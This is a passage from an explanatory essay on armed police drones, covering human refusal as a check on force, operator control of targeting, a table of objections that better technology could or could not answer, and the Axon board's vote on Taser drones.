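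Opponents can also argue that the state shouldn't be able to use force without people who are willing to carry it out. An officer ordered to pepper-spray a peaceful crowd can refuse, and a government that needs hundreds of officers has to worry that some of them will. Armed drones that chose their own targets would remove this check, and would remove it more completely if they never malfunctioned. Officers don't refuse bad orders as often as one would like, but the possibility of refusal still restrains the people who give those orders.

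A human operator preserves this check only if the operator really makes the decision. If software draws a box around a student and a pilot has two seconds to press a button, the pilot will probably usually accept the software's choice. A rule against automated force should therefore require the operator to identify the target and see the threat for themselves.

### "Not yet" and "never"

People who oppose a role for drones often combine objections that better technology could answer with objections that it couldn't. The table separates them.

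| Objection | Would better performance remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot or program may attack the wrong person | Mostly, if realistic drills showed very few errors | A second person who confirms the target |
| Drones can't pass through closed doors | Yes | Staff who can unlock doors remotely |
| A pilot may not recognise a surrender | Partly, with better cameras and sound | Using force only when officers are close enough to make an arrest |
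| Police may use force more often because it is easy | No, and a more effective weapon might increase it | Strict rules and discipline for officers who break them |
| Drones film people whom nobody suspects | No | Flying only to serious calls, and recording only at the scene |
| Stored video can reveal anyone's movements | No, and better recognition makes this easier | Early deletion and a warrant for searches |
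| Software decides that force is necessary | No | Leaving the decision to a person |

The Axon board's vote shows that some objections depend on institutions more than on machines. The majority thought it would be irresponsible to deploy Taser drones "today", because some police agencies don't enforce their own policies or hold officers to account. A better record of discipline might have changed their minds, though a more accurate Taser wouldn't have. Their rule against autonomous weapons had no such condition.

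This difference should affect who can lift a ban. A city that forbids pepper-spray drones because pilots might hit the wrong person can set a pass mark and reconsider when a supplier meets it. But if the city forbids software from choosing whom to attack because it believes a person must decide, a good test result is no reason to reconsider. This second kind of ban is weak if it appears only in a police department's policy, because the department may be able to rewrite it after one terrible shooting and a persuasive demonstration.
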